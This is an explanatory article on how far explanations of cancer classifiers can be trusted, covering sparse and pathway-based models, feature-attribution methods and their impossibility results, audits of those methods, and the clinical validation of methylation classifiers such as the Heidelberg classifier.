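The number λ sets the penalty for each term in the model. If λ is 0.01, the model gains a term only if that term reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The lasso, a related method, penalises the size of the weights instead of their number, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Bektaş and Gönen recommend it for picking a handful of predictors from thousands of genes.

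Some methylation data can be classified accurately from a short list of sites. *MethPed*, an early classifier for childhood brain tumours, used 900 sites, 100 for each of nine tumour types, and had an error rate of 1.7%. The model itself was not simple, because it combined those sites in a random forest.

More classes make this harder, especially if some are rare. In crossNN's training data, the tumour type with *MN1* changes had 21 cases out of 2,801, or 0.75%. With λ at 0.01, even a perfect rule for recognising that type would improve accuracy by less than the penalty for one extra term, so the best model by this measure would leave the type out. Developers can lower λ or give rare types more weight, but either change makes the model larger.

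A short list of sites is also a poor fit for quick nanopore sequencing, which reads a random subset of sites. In simulations, MethyLYZR was about 95% accurate with 7,500 random sites, roughly 2% of the number that crossNN uses. The same fraction of MethPed's 900 sites would be about 18. Laboratories can avoid this problem by using arrays or targeting the sites they need, but classifying whatever the sequencer reads requires a model with many inputs.

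As with the breast cancer gene signatures, many different short lists of sites may work equally well, so knowing exactly which sites a sparse model used doesn't show that those sites are special.

### Models built from known pathways

A developer can also group inputs into sets that biologists recognise, such as pathways, instead of using fewer inputs. Bektaş and Gönen did this with a kernel, or similarity measure, for each pathway. They report that their model for tumour volume was at least as accurate as methods such as random forests and used far fewer features. A doctor would still have to examine the similarity measure to find out how the genes within a pathway affected the result.

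P-NET builds biological pathways into a neural network. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) connected each gene only to the pathways it belongs to, and each pathway only to the broader processes that contain it. They used 3,007 pathways and trained the network on mutations and gains or losses of DNA in 1,013 prostate cancers (680 primary tumours and 333 advanced cancers that resisted treatment).

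P-NET had an AUC of 0.93 and outperformed a densely connected network with the same number of weights, most clearly when there were few training samples. On two outside groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. It also highlighted the gene *MDM4*. When P-NET's developers disabled that gene in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly. This is much better evidence for the model's explanation than finding well-known cancer genes on its list.

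Despite its named units, P-NET is not interpretable in the way a weighted sum is. Elmarakeby and colleagues had to use DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, to score the importance of its genes and pathways. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) tested how far to trust those scores by retraining P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights. The new versions predicted about as well as the original, but many importance scores changed.

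They then shuffled the labels, so that the network had nothing real to learn about cancer. Some genes and pathways still received high scores, mostly the same ones each time. These tended to lie on many routes through the network. *TP53*, one of the most studied cancer genes, scored no higher with the real labels than its position in the network would predict. *MDM4* and *AR*, the gene for the receptor that responds to male hormones, did score higher.

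Incomplete knowledge can make importance scores misleading. Researchers have linked well-studied genes to more pathways, so those genes have more connections in the network and can look important for that reason alone. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained the same design on four cancers, the importance scores were similar, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After they subtracted the scores from shuffled labels, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

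Genes missing from the database create the opposite problem. Esser-Skala and Fortelny's version of P-NET contained 9,229 genes, fewer than half of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. A gene outside the network can't affect the prediction or appear in the explanation, however important it is to the tumour. Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledge that the model depends on the quality of its pathway annotations.

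Pathway-based networks may predict well because they have fewer connections, whatever those connections represent. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compared these networks with versions that had randomised connections, and the random versions often performed as well or better. As with Venet and colleagues' random gene sets, accurate predictions don't show that the model's labels are biologically correct.

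*Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025), a study by P-NET's developers, found that P-NET did better than a random forest on mutations and DNA changes in the tumour, but worse on inherited variants, which were very rare in the data. In simulations, P-NET relied more on the separate effects of genes than on the way genes vary together. Stronger links between genes generally improved its predictions with 10,000 simulated patients, but mostly did not with 1,000. Many genomic datasets are closer to the smaller size, where a plain weighted sum might capture much of the same signal.

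For methylation, a developer would also have to decide which pathway each CpG site belongs to. That might be reasonable for a site in a gene's promoter, the DNA where the cell starts reading the gene. It makes less sense for sites in the long stretches of tightly packed DNA that Benfatto and colleagues found the Heidelberg classifier uses. A pathway model would have to either discard those sites, perhaps losing some accuracy, or assign them to genes they may have little to do with.

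## Do explanations added afterwards show what the model did?

Many developers keep a model that nobody can interpret and add a post-hoc explanation, usually a feature attribution. In tests, attributions sometimes identify what a model used. But different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Even a faithful attribution describes only one of many models that would have predicted equally well, so it may reveal little about the tumour.

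### Four ways to divide up a score

An invented model shows how the main methods differ. It scores a tumour from the activity of two genes, A and B:

score = 2A + 2AB

In the patient's tumour, both genes have the value 1, so the score is 4. In a reference sample, both genes and the score are 0.

**SHAP** uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It switches the genes from their reference values to the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. If A goes first, it adds 2 and B then adds 2. If B goes first, it adds nothing and A then adds 4. The averages are 3 for A and 1 for B. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

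φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, where n is the total number of inputs and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest come from reference samples. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With 10,000 CpG sites, there are 2^9,999 sets S for each site, so software has to estimate the sum or use shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

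**Integrated gradients** moves all the inputs gradually from the reference to the patient's values and measures how steeply the score responds to each:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the patient's data, x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves from x′ to x. The slope for A rises from 2 to 4, so its average is 3. The slope for B rises from 0 to 2, so its average is 1. Integrated gradients needs a model with slopes, so it can't explain the Heidelberg classifier, a random forest whose score changes in steps and is flat in between. DeepLIFT, which P-NET's developers used, also starts from a reference. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* describes it as tracing the difference in output back through the network to the inputs.

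**LIME** makes many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, usually a weighted sum. It picks the g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Each z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For values very close to this patient's, the score rises by about 4 for each unit of A and 2 for each unit of B, so LIME's weights would be about 4 and 2.

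**In silico mutagenesis** is for models that read DNA sequences. Software changes one letter at a time and records the effect:

effect = f(sequence with one letter changed) − f(original sequence)

Each letter has three alternatives, so a sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 runs. The same idea works for the two genes, where setting A back to 0 lowers the score by 4 and setting B back to 0 lowers it by 2.

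| Method | A | B | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3 | 1 | Average contribution over all orders |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | Average sensitivity on the way from the reference to the patient |
| LIME | About 4 | About 2 | Sensitivity close to the patient |
| Changing one input | 4 | 2 | Loss when that input alone goes back to the reference |

All of these numbers are correct. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the score of 4 into parts that add up to 4. Setting each gene to 0 separately gives changes that add up to 6, because the term 2AB disappears both times and is counted twice. A laboratory report that gave a contribution for gene A without naming the method would be hard to interpret.

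### Genes that carry the same information

Now suppose that A and B always have equal values, which is nearly true of genes that a cell switches on together. One model computes 2A and another computes A + B, so their predictions are identical for every tumour. For a patient with both genes at 1, all four methods give A a contribution of 2 and B a contribution of 0 in the first model, but give each gene a contribution of 1 in the second.

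Both attributions are faithful to their models, but they don't describe the tumour's biology. A biologist who saw only the first would conclude that B is irrelevant, and one who saw only the second would conclude that the genes matter equally. The difference comes from which of two equally good formulas training happened to produce.

One version of SHAP removes the disagreement by filling in missing inputs with realistic values. When A is known to be 1, it sets B to 1 as well. Each gene then gets a credit of 1 in both models, because either gene alone is enough to determine the score. But one of the models never uses gene B, so crediting it there would mislead a developer looking for faults.

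Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that every ranking of inputs must make this kind of compromise between faithfulness, stability and completeness, and they checked the proof with the computer program Lean. A ranking is faithful if it orders inputs by their importance in the model, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and complete if it places every input above or below every other.

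Suppose retraining can produce two equally good models, one that relies more on feature A and one that relies more on feature B. A faithful ranking must put A above B for the first model and B above A for the second, so it can't also be stable, which would require the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves A and B unranked, which makes it incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. The severity depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain, so whichever of two correlated genes it picks first gets most of the credit. In their idealised calculation, that gene gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, this is about five times as much. In a random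 forest the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows, though their argument for this is informal. The Heidelberg classifier has thousands of trees, so its imbalance should be small, but a forest that shares credit evenly among fifty similar sites will make each of them look unimportant.

One remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their attributions. Pairs of inputs then swap order in the ranking less than 1% of the time, but inputs that carry the same information are ranked as ties.

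Averaging can also produce an explanation that fits no model. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumours from normal tissue, using gene expression data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The models were trained on different patients and with penalties of different strengths on large weights. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, yet they ranked different genes highest. The gene *HMGCS2* was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits of the patients, and never for weakly penalised ones. *CCK* was in the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and in 87 for weakly penalised ones. SHAP gives the same explanation for the same logistic regression model, so the differences in its results came from the models.

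Bensmail then imitated the common practice of training models with a range of penalties, averaging their explanations and publishing the top 50 genes. On average, the list shared 41 genes with the most similar single model, but which model that was depended largely on the range chosen. *HMGCS2* appeared in none of 50 simulated reports. When Bensmail reconstructed a published biomarker study and retrained its model on 20 resamples of the patients, the most similar model shared only 23 genes with the averaged list, and no gene on that list was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

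These results don't contradict those of Caraker and colleagues, because the two teams averaged differently. Bensmail kept the plus and minus signs, so a gene's effects can cancel out if it raises the score in some models and lowers it in others. Caraker and colleagues averaged only the sizes of the effects.

*RoSHAP* (2026) shows that in the Golub data, a widely used set of leukaemia samples, SHAP's top three genes change depending on how patients are split into training and test groups. A researcher who chose the top three from one split for laboratory follow-up could spend money on genes that would not make the top three under another.

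### An audit of explanations in genomics

All four methods agreed on the models 2A and A + B because those models are so simple, but they often disagree on real genomic models. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) examined how researchers check their explanations and then tested five methods.

They searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts combined terms for explanation, genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each paper and filled in a form. One team member checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's entries.

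Most of the papers (86%) used a single explanation method. In nearly half, researchers judged the explanations by eye, for example by checking whether the highlighted regions made sense, and in 2.81% (about 100 papers) they tested them in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three examples in which the explanation matched known biology, typically without reporting how many others the researchers had looked at or whether any had failed. The search terms were broad and included "protein" and "feature importance", so the figures describe computational biology in general more than cancer classification.

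For their own tests, Zhou and colleagues chose a task with a known answer, predicting whether a given transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at particular short sequences and help control genes. If a model has learned the real signal, a good explanation should point to the binding site, and the public database UniBind records where those sites are.

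The researchers trained three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) on five proteins, with about 289,000 training sequences and 11,500 test sequences. They then applied five explanation methods other than SHAP: integrated gradients, LIME, in silico mutagenesis, DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how much a change at one position alters the model's predictions at the others.

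#### Agreement between methods

Zhou and colleagues first compared how the methods ranked the positions in a sequence. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The two methods that agreed most closely, in silico mutagenesis and LIME, had an average correlation of 0.373. Integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian had a correlation of −0.021.

They also compared each method's top 20 positions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. That means the two methods agreed on about 13 of 20 positions, or roughly two-thirds. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions, and 13/27 is 0.48. Zhou and colleagues misread the result as showing that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions.

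Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as they did for the score 2A + 2AB. The Categorical Jacobian especially differs from the others because it measures links between positions, not the effect of a position on the binding prediction. DNABERT-2 had also learned little about the protein MAX, for which it was only 58.7% accurate, so the methods had hardly any signal to agree on in that case.

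#### Deletion tests

To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues blanked out positions in the sequence, from most to least important. If the method has found what the model relies on, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly. They also started from a blank sequence and restored the most important positions first.

In the deletion test for the protein CTCF on the Nucleotide Transformer, the predicted probability fell fastest using the ranking from in silico mutagenesis, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian did worst. In silico mutagenesis has an advantage in this test because it ranks DNA letters by changing them and measuring the effect on the prediction. For most of the five proteins, integrated gradients did best, though its results varied widely.

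For the proteins SP1 and TBP, the predicted probability stayed close to its starting level as positions were blanked, whichever method ranked them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drove the predictions, but there are other possible reasons. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. If the model judged a sequence by its overall mix of letters, no small group of positions would be decisive and every ranking would fail. A model may also respond oddly to blanks, which real DNA doesn't contain. Blanking positions in random order would help separate these possibilities, but Zhou and colleagues don't discuss how a random order performed.

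#### Overlap with known binding sites

Finally, they took the stretch of DNA with the highest total importance in each sequence and measured how much of it overlapped the known binding site, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives the results for the Nucleotide Transformer, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Why they chose it | Model accuracy | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
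| CTCF | Long, clear binding sequence | 95.0% | Above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Clear binding sequence | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short binding sequence, about six letters | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the Categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in GC-rich regions | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in AT-rich regions | 85.3% | Near 0 |

The methods succeeded on CTCF, where many sequences had almost perfect overlap. They did poorly on MAX, although Zhou and colleagues had picked it as an easy case that any valid method must get right. The model for GATA1 was nearly as accurate as the one for CTCF, so good predictions did not guarantee good explanations.

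This last test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If the SP1 model relied on the mix of letters, an explanation pointing to the binding site would have been wrong about the model. Low overlap can mean that the explanation failed or that the model learned a shortcut, and only the deletion tests can help tell which.

The results don't transfer directly to cancer classifiers. Binding depends on a few neighbouring DNA letters, whereas a tumour type affects thousands of genes or CpG sites at once. Methylation classifiers also have no equivalent of UniBind, because nobody has a list of the sites they should use for each tumour type.

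### Tests on tumour data

A few teams have run similar tests on gene expression in tumours. In *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (2023), Bontonou, Haget and colleagues trained models to sort 9,680 tumours into 33 cancer types from the activity of 16,335 genes. A logistic regression reached 93.2% balanced accuracy, which weights every cancer type equally, and a neural network reached 94.7%.

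They ranked the genes for each tumour with integrated gradients and then replaced genes with their average values. For the logistic regression, they could replace all but the top 49 genes without affecting the prediction, so those 49 were sufficient. But they had to remove the top 817 before the prediction suffered, so the 49 were not necessary. (They calculated both numbers from rounded scores. The scores in their table give about 57 and 700, which leads to the same conclusion.)

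The explanation was faithful in one sense, since the genes it named were enough on their own to make the prediction. But Bontonou and colleagues found that any 800 genes picked at random were enough for good accuracy, even when they excluded the most important ones. A pathologist who read that a diagnosis "rests on" 49 genes might wrongly assume that it would change without them.

Bontonou and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew which genes defined each cancer type. In the harder of two simulations, the logistic regression classified 99.9% of samples correctly, but only 43% of the genes that defined a type were among the most important genes. When they spread each gene's importance over the genes correlated with it, the figure rose to 96%. This is encouraging for explanations that name groups of genes instead of single ones, but the simulation favours that approach because they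 built it from pathways of correlated genes.

Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, compared six methods on neural networks that predicted survival in 15 types of cancer. They trained 50 networks for each type and measured how much each method's top 100 genes overlapped between networks, with 0 meaning the overlap expected by chance and 1 a perfect match. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, was the most stable overall, with a median above 0.41 for lower-grade glioma. Permutation importance, the shuffling method that Sill and colleagues used to choose the Heidelberg classifier's sites, had a median of about 0.02 across all the cancers.

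Zuo and colleagues attribute this failure to unrealistic data. Shuffling one gene produces combinations of gene activity that no tumour has, and a network's response to them may be meaningless. Redundancy could be a simpler, additional cause. If other genes carry the same information, shuffling one of them does little harm, so its importance is close to zero and chance decides which genes rank highest. Permutation importance then correctly shows that the network doesn't need any particular gene, but it can't show which genes the network uses together. A list made this way, such as the Heidelberg classifier's 10,000 sites, can still support accurate classification without reliably showing which sites matter most.

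Zuo and colleagues also suggest that stability can be used as a proxy for biological validity, because more stable explanations contained more genes associated with survival. Esser-Skala and Fortelny's test of P-NET with shuffled labels gives reason to doubt this, because the network's design alone made some of its explanations stable. Zuo and colleagues did not test whether removing the top genes changed the networks' predictions, so their ranking of methods is weak evidence of how faithful each method's explanations are.

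Explanation methods disagree on gene expression data as well as on DNA sequences. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* compared the 20 genes that three methods ranked highest for a network trained on gene expression in blood. No gene was on all three lists, and SHAP and permutation importance shared only two.

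None of these deletion tests used a methylation classifier. For those models, researchers have instead counted what the trees in a random forest do, as Benfatto and colleagues did for the Heidelberg classifier. Maas and colleagues made a similar count for a random forest that separates six classes of meningioma, recording whether low or high methylation at each site pointed to a class. These counts come directly from the forest, so they avoid the approximations of SHAP or LIME. But to measure how much one patient's score depends on those sites, someone would have to replace the values and run the classifier again, as the engineer did with the invented glioma report in the first section.

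### What the mathematics rules out

Better software would not remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that users usually consider strengths. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average reference score. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" differently.) It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

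Suppose two models each score a tumour using only the methylation at one CpG site. The reference value is 0.2 and the patient's value is 0.6.

| Methylation at the site | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 (patient) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Any complete method must give the site an attribution of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 in both models. But slightly higher methylation would raise the patient's score in model 1 and lower it in model 2, so a doctor who took the positive attribution to mean that more methylation raises the score would be wrong about model 2.

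Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and other flexible models, such pairs exist for any behaviour near the patient's value that someone might want to tell apart. If a reader uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, the guaranteed success rates obey:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to recognise a rising score at least 80% of the time can't also be guaranteed to recognise a falling one more than 20% of the time. Guessing at random, with "rising" 80% of the time and "falling" the rest of the time, does just as well.

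This describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the attributions could predict what happened when they changed one input slightly. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods did about as badly as guessing.

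The attributions are still correct despite this result. The 0.40 accurately describes how far the patient's score is from the reference score. But researchers do make the mistake of using attributions to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

The theorem also does not cover simple models such as a plain weighted sum, where most attribution methods give the right answer. For complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question first, then running the model many times with the relevant inputs changed. This takes more computing than a single attribution but gives a direct answer.

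### Can several methods together find the errors?

Defenders of these methods accept that each has blind spots and argue for using several. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review of models that predict gene activity from DNA, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) recommend using attributions to form hypotheses and simulated experiments to test them. In such experiments, researchers can delete a feature to see whether the prediction requires it, or insert it into many random sequences to see whether it is enough to produce the effect. Nagai and colleagues add that an explanation may mislead because the model generalises poorly, not because the explanation method is at fault.

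Two explanation methods can be more informative together than alone. Suppose a model's score is the larger of the values for genes A and B, and both values are 1 in the patient and 0 in the reference. Setting either gene alone to 0 leaves the score at 1, so testing single changes suggests that neither gene matters. SHAP, however, gives each gene 0.5. This disagreement suggests that the genes can replace each other, which the researcher can confirm by setting both to 0 and seeing the score fall from 1 to 0.

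Combining the methods helped because they disagreed and the researcher could run a further test. Agreement is weaker evidence, since methods can share a fault. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most closely in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of top positions, but both compare the sequence with a reference, so a badly chosen reference could distort both results in the same way. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods failed. Every method applied to model 2A would correctly show that gene B is irrelevant to the model, but the gene may still matter in the disease.

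Nagai and colleagues review the methods but don't measure how often combining them catches errors that a single method misses. They also warn that simulated experiments are only as good as the model's predictions for sequences unlike its training data, and many altered sequences are unlike it. This limitation matters a great deal to a biologist who uses the simulation in place of an experiment on cells, but less to a developer who only wants to know what the model computes, because even a wrong prediction shows how the model behaves.

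### Reasons written by language models

Language models are starting to supply a different kind of explanation. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that these models increasingly help to interpret mutations by combining a patient's genomic and clinical data with the published literature. Such a model can classify a mutation as harmful and give its reasons in a paragraph that reads like an expert's. İlgen and colleagues caution that an explanation can be convincing even when the evidence is uncertain or incomplete.

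One proposal is to let doctors trace a recommendation to the papers, databases and clinical observations behind it. A doctor could then check whether a cited study exists and supports the claim, much as radiologists could compare written reasoning with the scan. This tests whether the reasons are good, but not whether they determined the answer. A model could classify a mutation as harmful because it is in a famous cancer gene, and then find a study to cite.

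A deletion test can address that too. Suppose the model writes that a mutation is harmful because a laboratory study found that it disables the protein. A tester can remove the study from the model's input, or reverse its finding, and run the model again. If the model still classifies the mutation as harmful, the study may have had no influence, or the remaining evidence may have been enough. To find out which, the tester would have to remove all the evidence that supports the same conclusion, as with correlated genes.

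Even a faithful written explanation can make weak evidence seem stronger than it is. Under the professional guidelines that İlgen and colleagues describe, a computational prediction that a mutation is harmful counts only as supporting evidence, while a validated laboratory experiment can count as strong evidence. In fluent prose, the two can sound equally convincing unless the model labels the strength of each.

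## What evidence must a clinical classifier provide, and can it replace an explanation?

If explanations are this hard to trust, a developer might do better to leave the classifier unexplained and show that it works. Laboratories already do this for tests whose chemistry few doctors could describe. Showing that a classifier works takes several kinds of evidence, because it can measure a sample accurately and still give the wrong diagnosis, or give the right diagnosis without helping the patient.

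Strong evidence of this kind is a better reason to adopt a classifier than most explanations available today. But it describes groups of patients, so it is weakest for rare tumours and unusual patients, which are often the cases pathologists are unsure about.

### Repeating the measurement

Analytical validity comes first, because later evidence is of little use if the same tissue gives different results on different days. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* reports that a team at Sidra Medicine in Doha ran DNA from one child's medulloblastoma in 17 separate experiments and scored it with version 12.8 of the Heidelberg classifier and with Methylscape, a classifier from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

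The Heidelberg scores for the broad tumour type were nearly identical each time, but those for the class and subclass varied somewhat. The NIH scores did not vary in this way. In one batch, the control sample had unusually few readable CpG sites and scored below 0.9, which alerted the team to a technical fault. These runs show that the test is repeatable for one tumour, but a sample that scores close to the threshold could pass in one run and fail in another.

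A tumour can also vary from one part to another. *DNA methylation alterations across time and space in paediatric brain tumours* reports on 121 samples, including three to seven biopsies from each of 11 tumours and pairs of samples from 35 patients whose cancer had returned. The broad tumour type was generally stable, and 102 samples scored at least 0.9.

Laboratories must check how tissue preservation affects each classifier separately. The Doha team compared frozen and formalin-fixed tissue from nine tumours and found no significant difference in scores, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in nine pairs. In *DNA methylation‐based profiling of bone and soft tissue tumours*, a validation of a different classifier, formalin-fixed samples scored lower than frozen ones.

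Low tumour purity, meaning a small share of tumour cells in the sample, causes a more serious failure. In *Spatial heterogeneity in DNA methylation and chromosomal alterations*, the Heidelberg classifier labelled 7 of 126 tumour biopsies as normal tissue. These patients had tumours, even though the label may fairly describe the samples.

A pathologist can't always prevent this by looking at the slide first. Two of the Doha tumours were also classified as normal tissue, although tumour cells seemed to make up more than 70% of the tissue on the slide. The team suspects that the DNA came from a part of the block with fewer tumour cells. In *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, 17.6% of 1,481 specimens scored below 0.84. One measure of purity differed between the high- and low-scoring groups, but the amount of DNA did not.

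### Locking the model

Evidence about a classifier applies only to the version that produced it. Developers therefore need to lock the model before testing it by fixing its inputs, weights, data-cleaning software and cutoffs. If they adjust these after seeing the test results, the test data become training data. After the failure of the Duke chemotherapy signatures, the Institute of Medicine recommended that developers fully specify and lock a test before using it in a clinical trial.

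Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising prediction models, compare a model to a drug or device, which a company develops once and others can evaluate many times. A sound evaluation of a poorly made model will show how poor it is, while a bad evaluation leaves even a well-made model's true performance unknown.

Even when a model is fixed, a patient's score can depend partly on whose samples the laboratory ran that day, if the data-cleaning software adjusts each sample to match the others in its batch. The developer would have to lock the cleaning step too, for example by adjusting every sample to the same stored reference.

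### A cutoff that failed on new patients

External validation tests the locked model on patients from places that supplied no training data. It can reveal failures that cross-validation hides, as a study of lung cancer shows. In *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Lung Adenocarcinoma and Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, Almufareh, Tehsin and colleagues (2026) used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas to train a neural network to distinguish the two most common types of lung cancer by methylation at 5,000 CpG sites. They then tested it on held-back tumours from the same collection and on two outside groups.

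| Test patients | Correct | AUC | Adenocarcinomas labelled squamous | Squamous cancers labelled adenocarcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 from the same collection | 96.9% | 0.998 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 28 |
| 444 from a European study | 65.5% | 0.939 | 147 of 322 | 6 of 122 |
| 106 from another group | 82.1% | 0.993 | 19 of 83 | 0 of 23 |

On the European patients, the network did worse than a rule that calls every tumour an adenocarcinoma, which would have been right 72.5% of the time. The errors could have affected treatment, because some adenocarcinomas have mutations in *EGFR* or changes in *ALK* that specific drugs target. A patient whose adenocarcinoma was mislabelled might never be tested for these mutations or changes.

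The AUC stayed high because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. Suppose adenocarcinomas score 0.2 and squamous cancers 0.8 at one hospital, and differences in processing raise these scores to 0.6 and 0.95 at another. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is still 1. But with a cutoff of 0.5, every adenocarcinoma at the second hospital is labeled squamous. The model's calibration has failed, meaning that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

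Almufareh and colleagues also explained the network with SHAP and concluded that it had captured relevant biology instead of irrelevant features of the data. This may be true, but the explanation did not show that the network would mislabel almost half of the European adenocarcinomas.

A laboratory can sometimes repair calibration by choosing a new cutoff. The team lowered the cutoff to 0.29 for a second network, trained on the European patients, and correctly classified 101 of the 106 patients in the smallest group. They chose that cutoff using the same 106 patients, so it still needs to be tested on others. The paper also reports 648 tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas in one place and 722 in another, so the figures for that collection are less certain than those for the outside groups.

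External validation is never complete, because there is always another hospital with different patients and equipment. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A developer can show only that a model worked for certain patients, in certain places, at a certain time.

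### The arithmetic of rare tumours

High accuracy can conceal poor results for a rare tumour. Sensitivity is the share of tumours of a given type that the classifier finds, and specificity is the share of other tumours that it correctly excludes. A doctor who receives a positive result needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are right:

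PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 tumours with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% for one tumour type. Prevalence here is the share of the tested tumours that belong to that type.

| Prevalence | Cases found | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
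| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the classifier correctly identifies whether a tumour is of this type in 99% of cases, yet about half of its positive results are wrong. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false positives from 99 to about 10 and make 91% of positive results right. But to show that the specificity is at least 99.9%, a developer would have to test about 3,000 tumours of other types without a false positive.

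Sensitivity is just as hard to establish. If a classifier correctly identifies all five cases of a rare tumour in a test set, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%, because a classifier with that sensitivity would get all five right about one time in 20. Ruling out a sensitivity below 95% with the same confidence would require 59 correct results out of 59. Testing all 184 subclasses of the Heidelberg classifier this way would require 10,856 tumours, more than the 7,495 in its training set. Collecting enough cases of the rarest types would take many years.

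A classifier's score has the same weakness. Developers deliberately collect rare tumours, so these may be more common in the reference set than in the clinic. Suppose a type makes up 1% of the tumours used for calibration but 0.1% of those in a hospital. If the tumours are otherwise alike, a score of 0.94 for that type corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 at that hospital.

In practice, pathologists choose which cases to test. If the slide already suggests the rare type, the prevalence among such cases might be 10%, and a positive result is then usually right. A second test helps even more if it is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. At a prevalence of 1%, a patient with one positive result has a 49% chance of having the tumour, and a second positive result from such a test raises this to 99%. Sequencing a gene might provide this kind of test. A second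 methylation classifier that uses the same chip is less likely to, because a poor sample could cause errors in both.

### Two classifiers on 96 children

Clinical validity is the match between a classifier's result and the patient's actual disease. The Doha team assessed this for the Heidelberg and NIH classifiers with samples from 96 children. There were 75 brain tumours, 11 tumours from elsewhere in the body and 10 brain lesions that were not tumours at all, according to the study's table of patients. (Its abstract swaps the last two numbers.)

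| | Heidelberg | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours scoring at least 0.9 for the broad type | 59 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Brain tumours where the result agreed with the pathologist | 66 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
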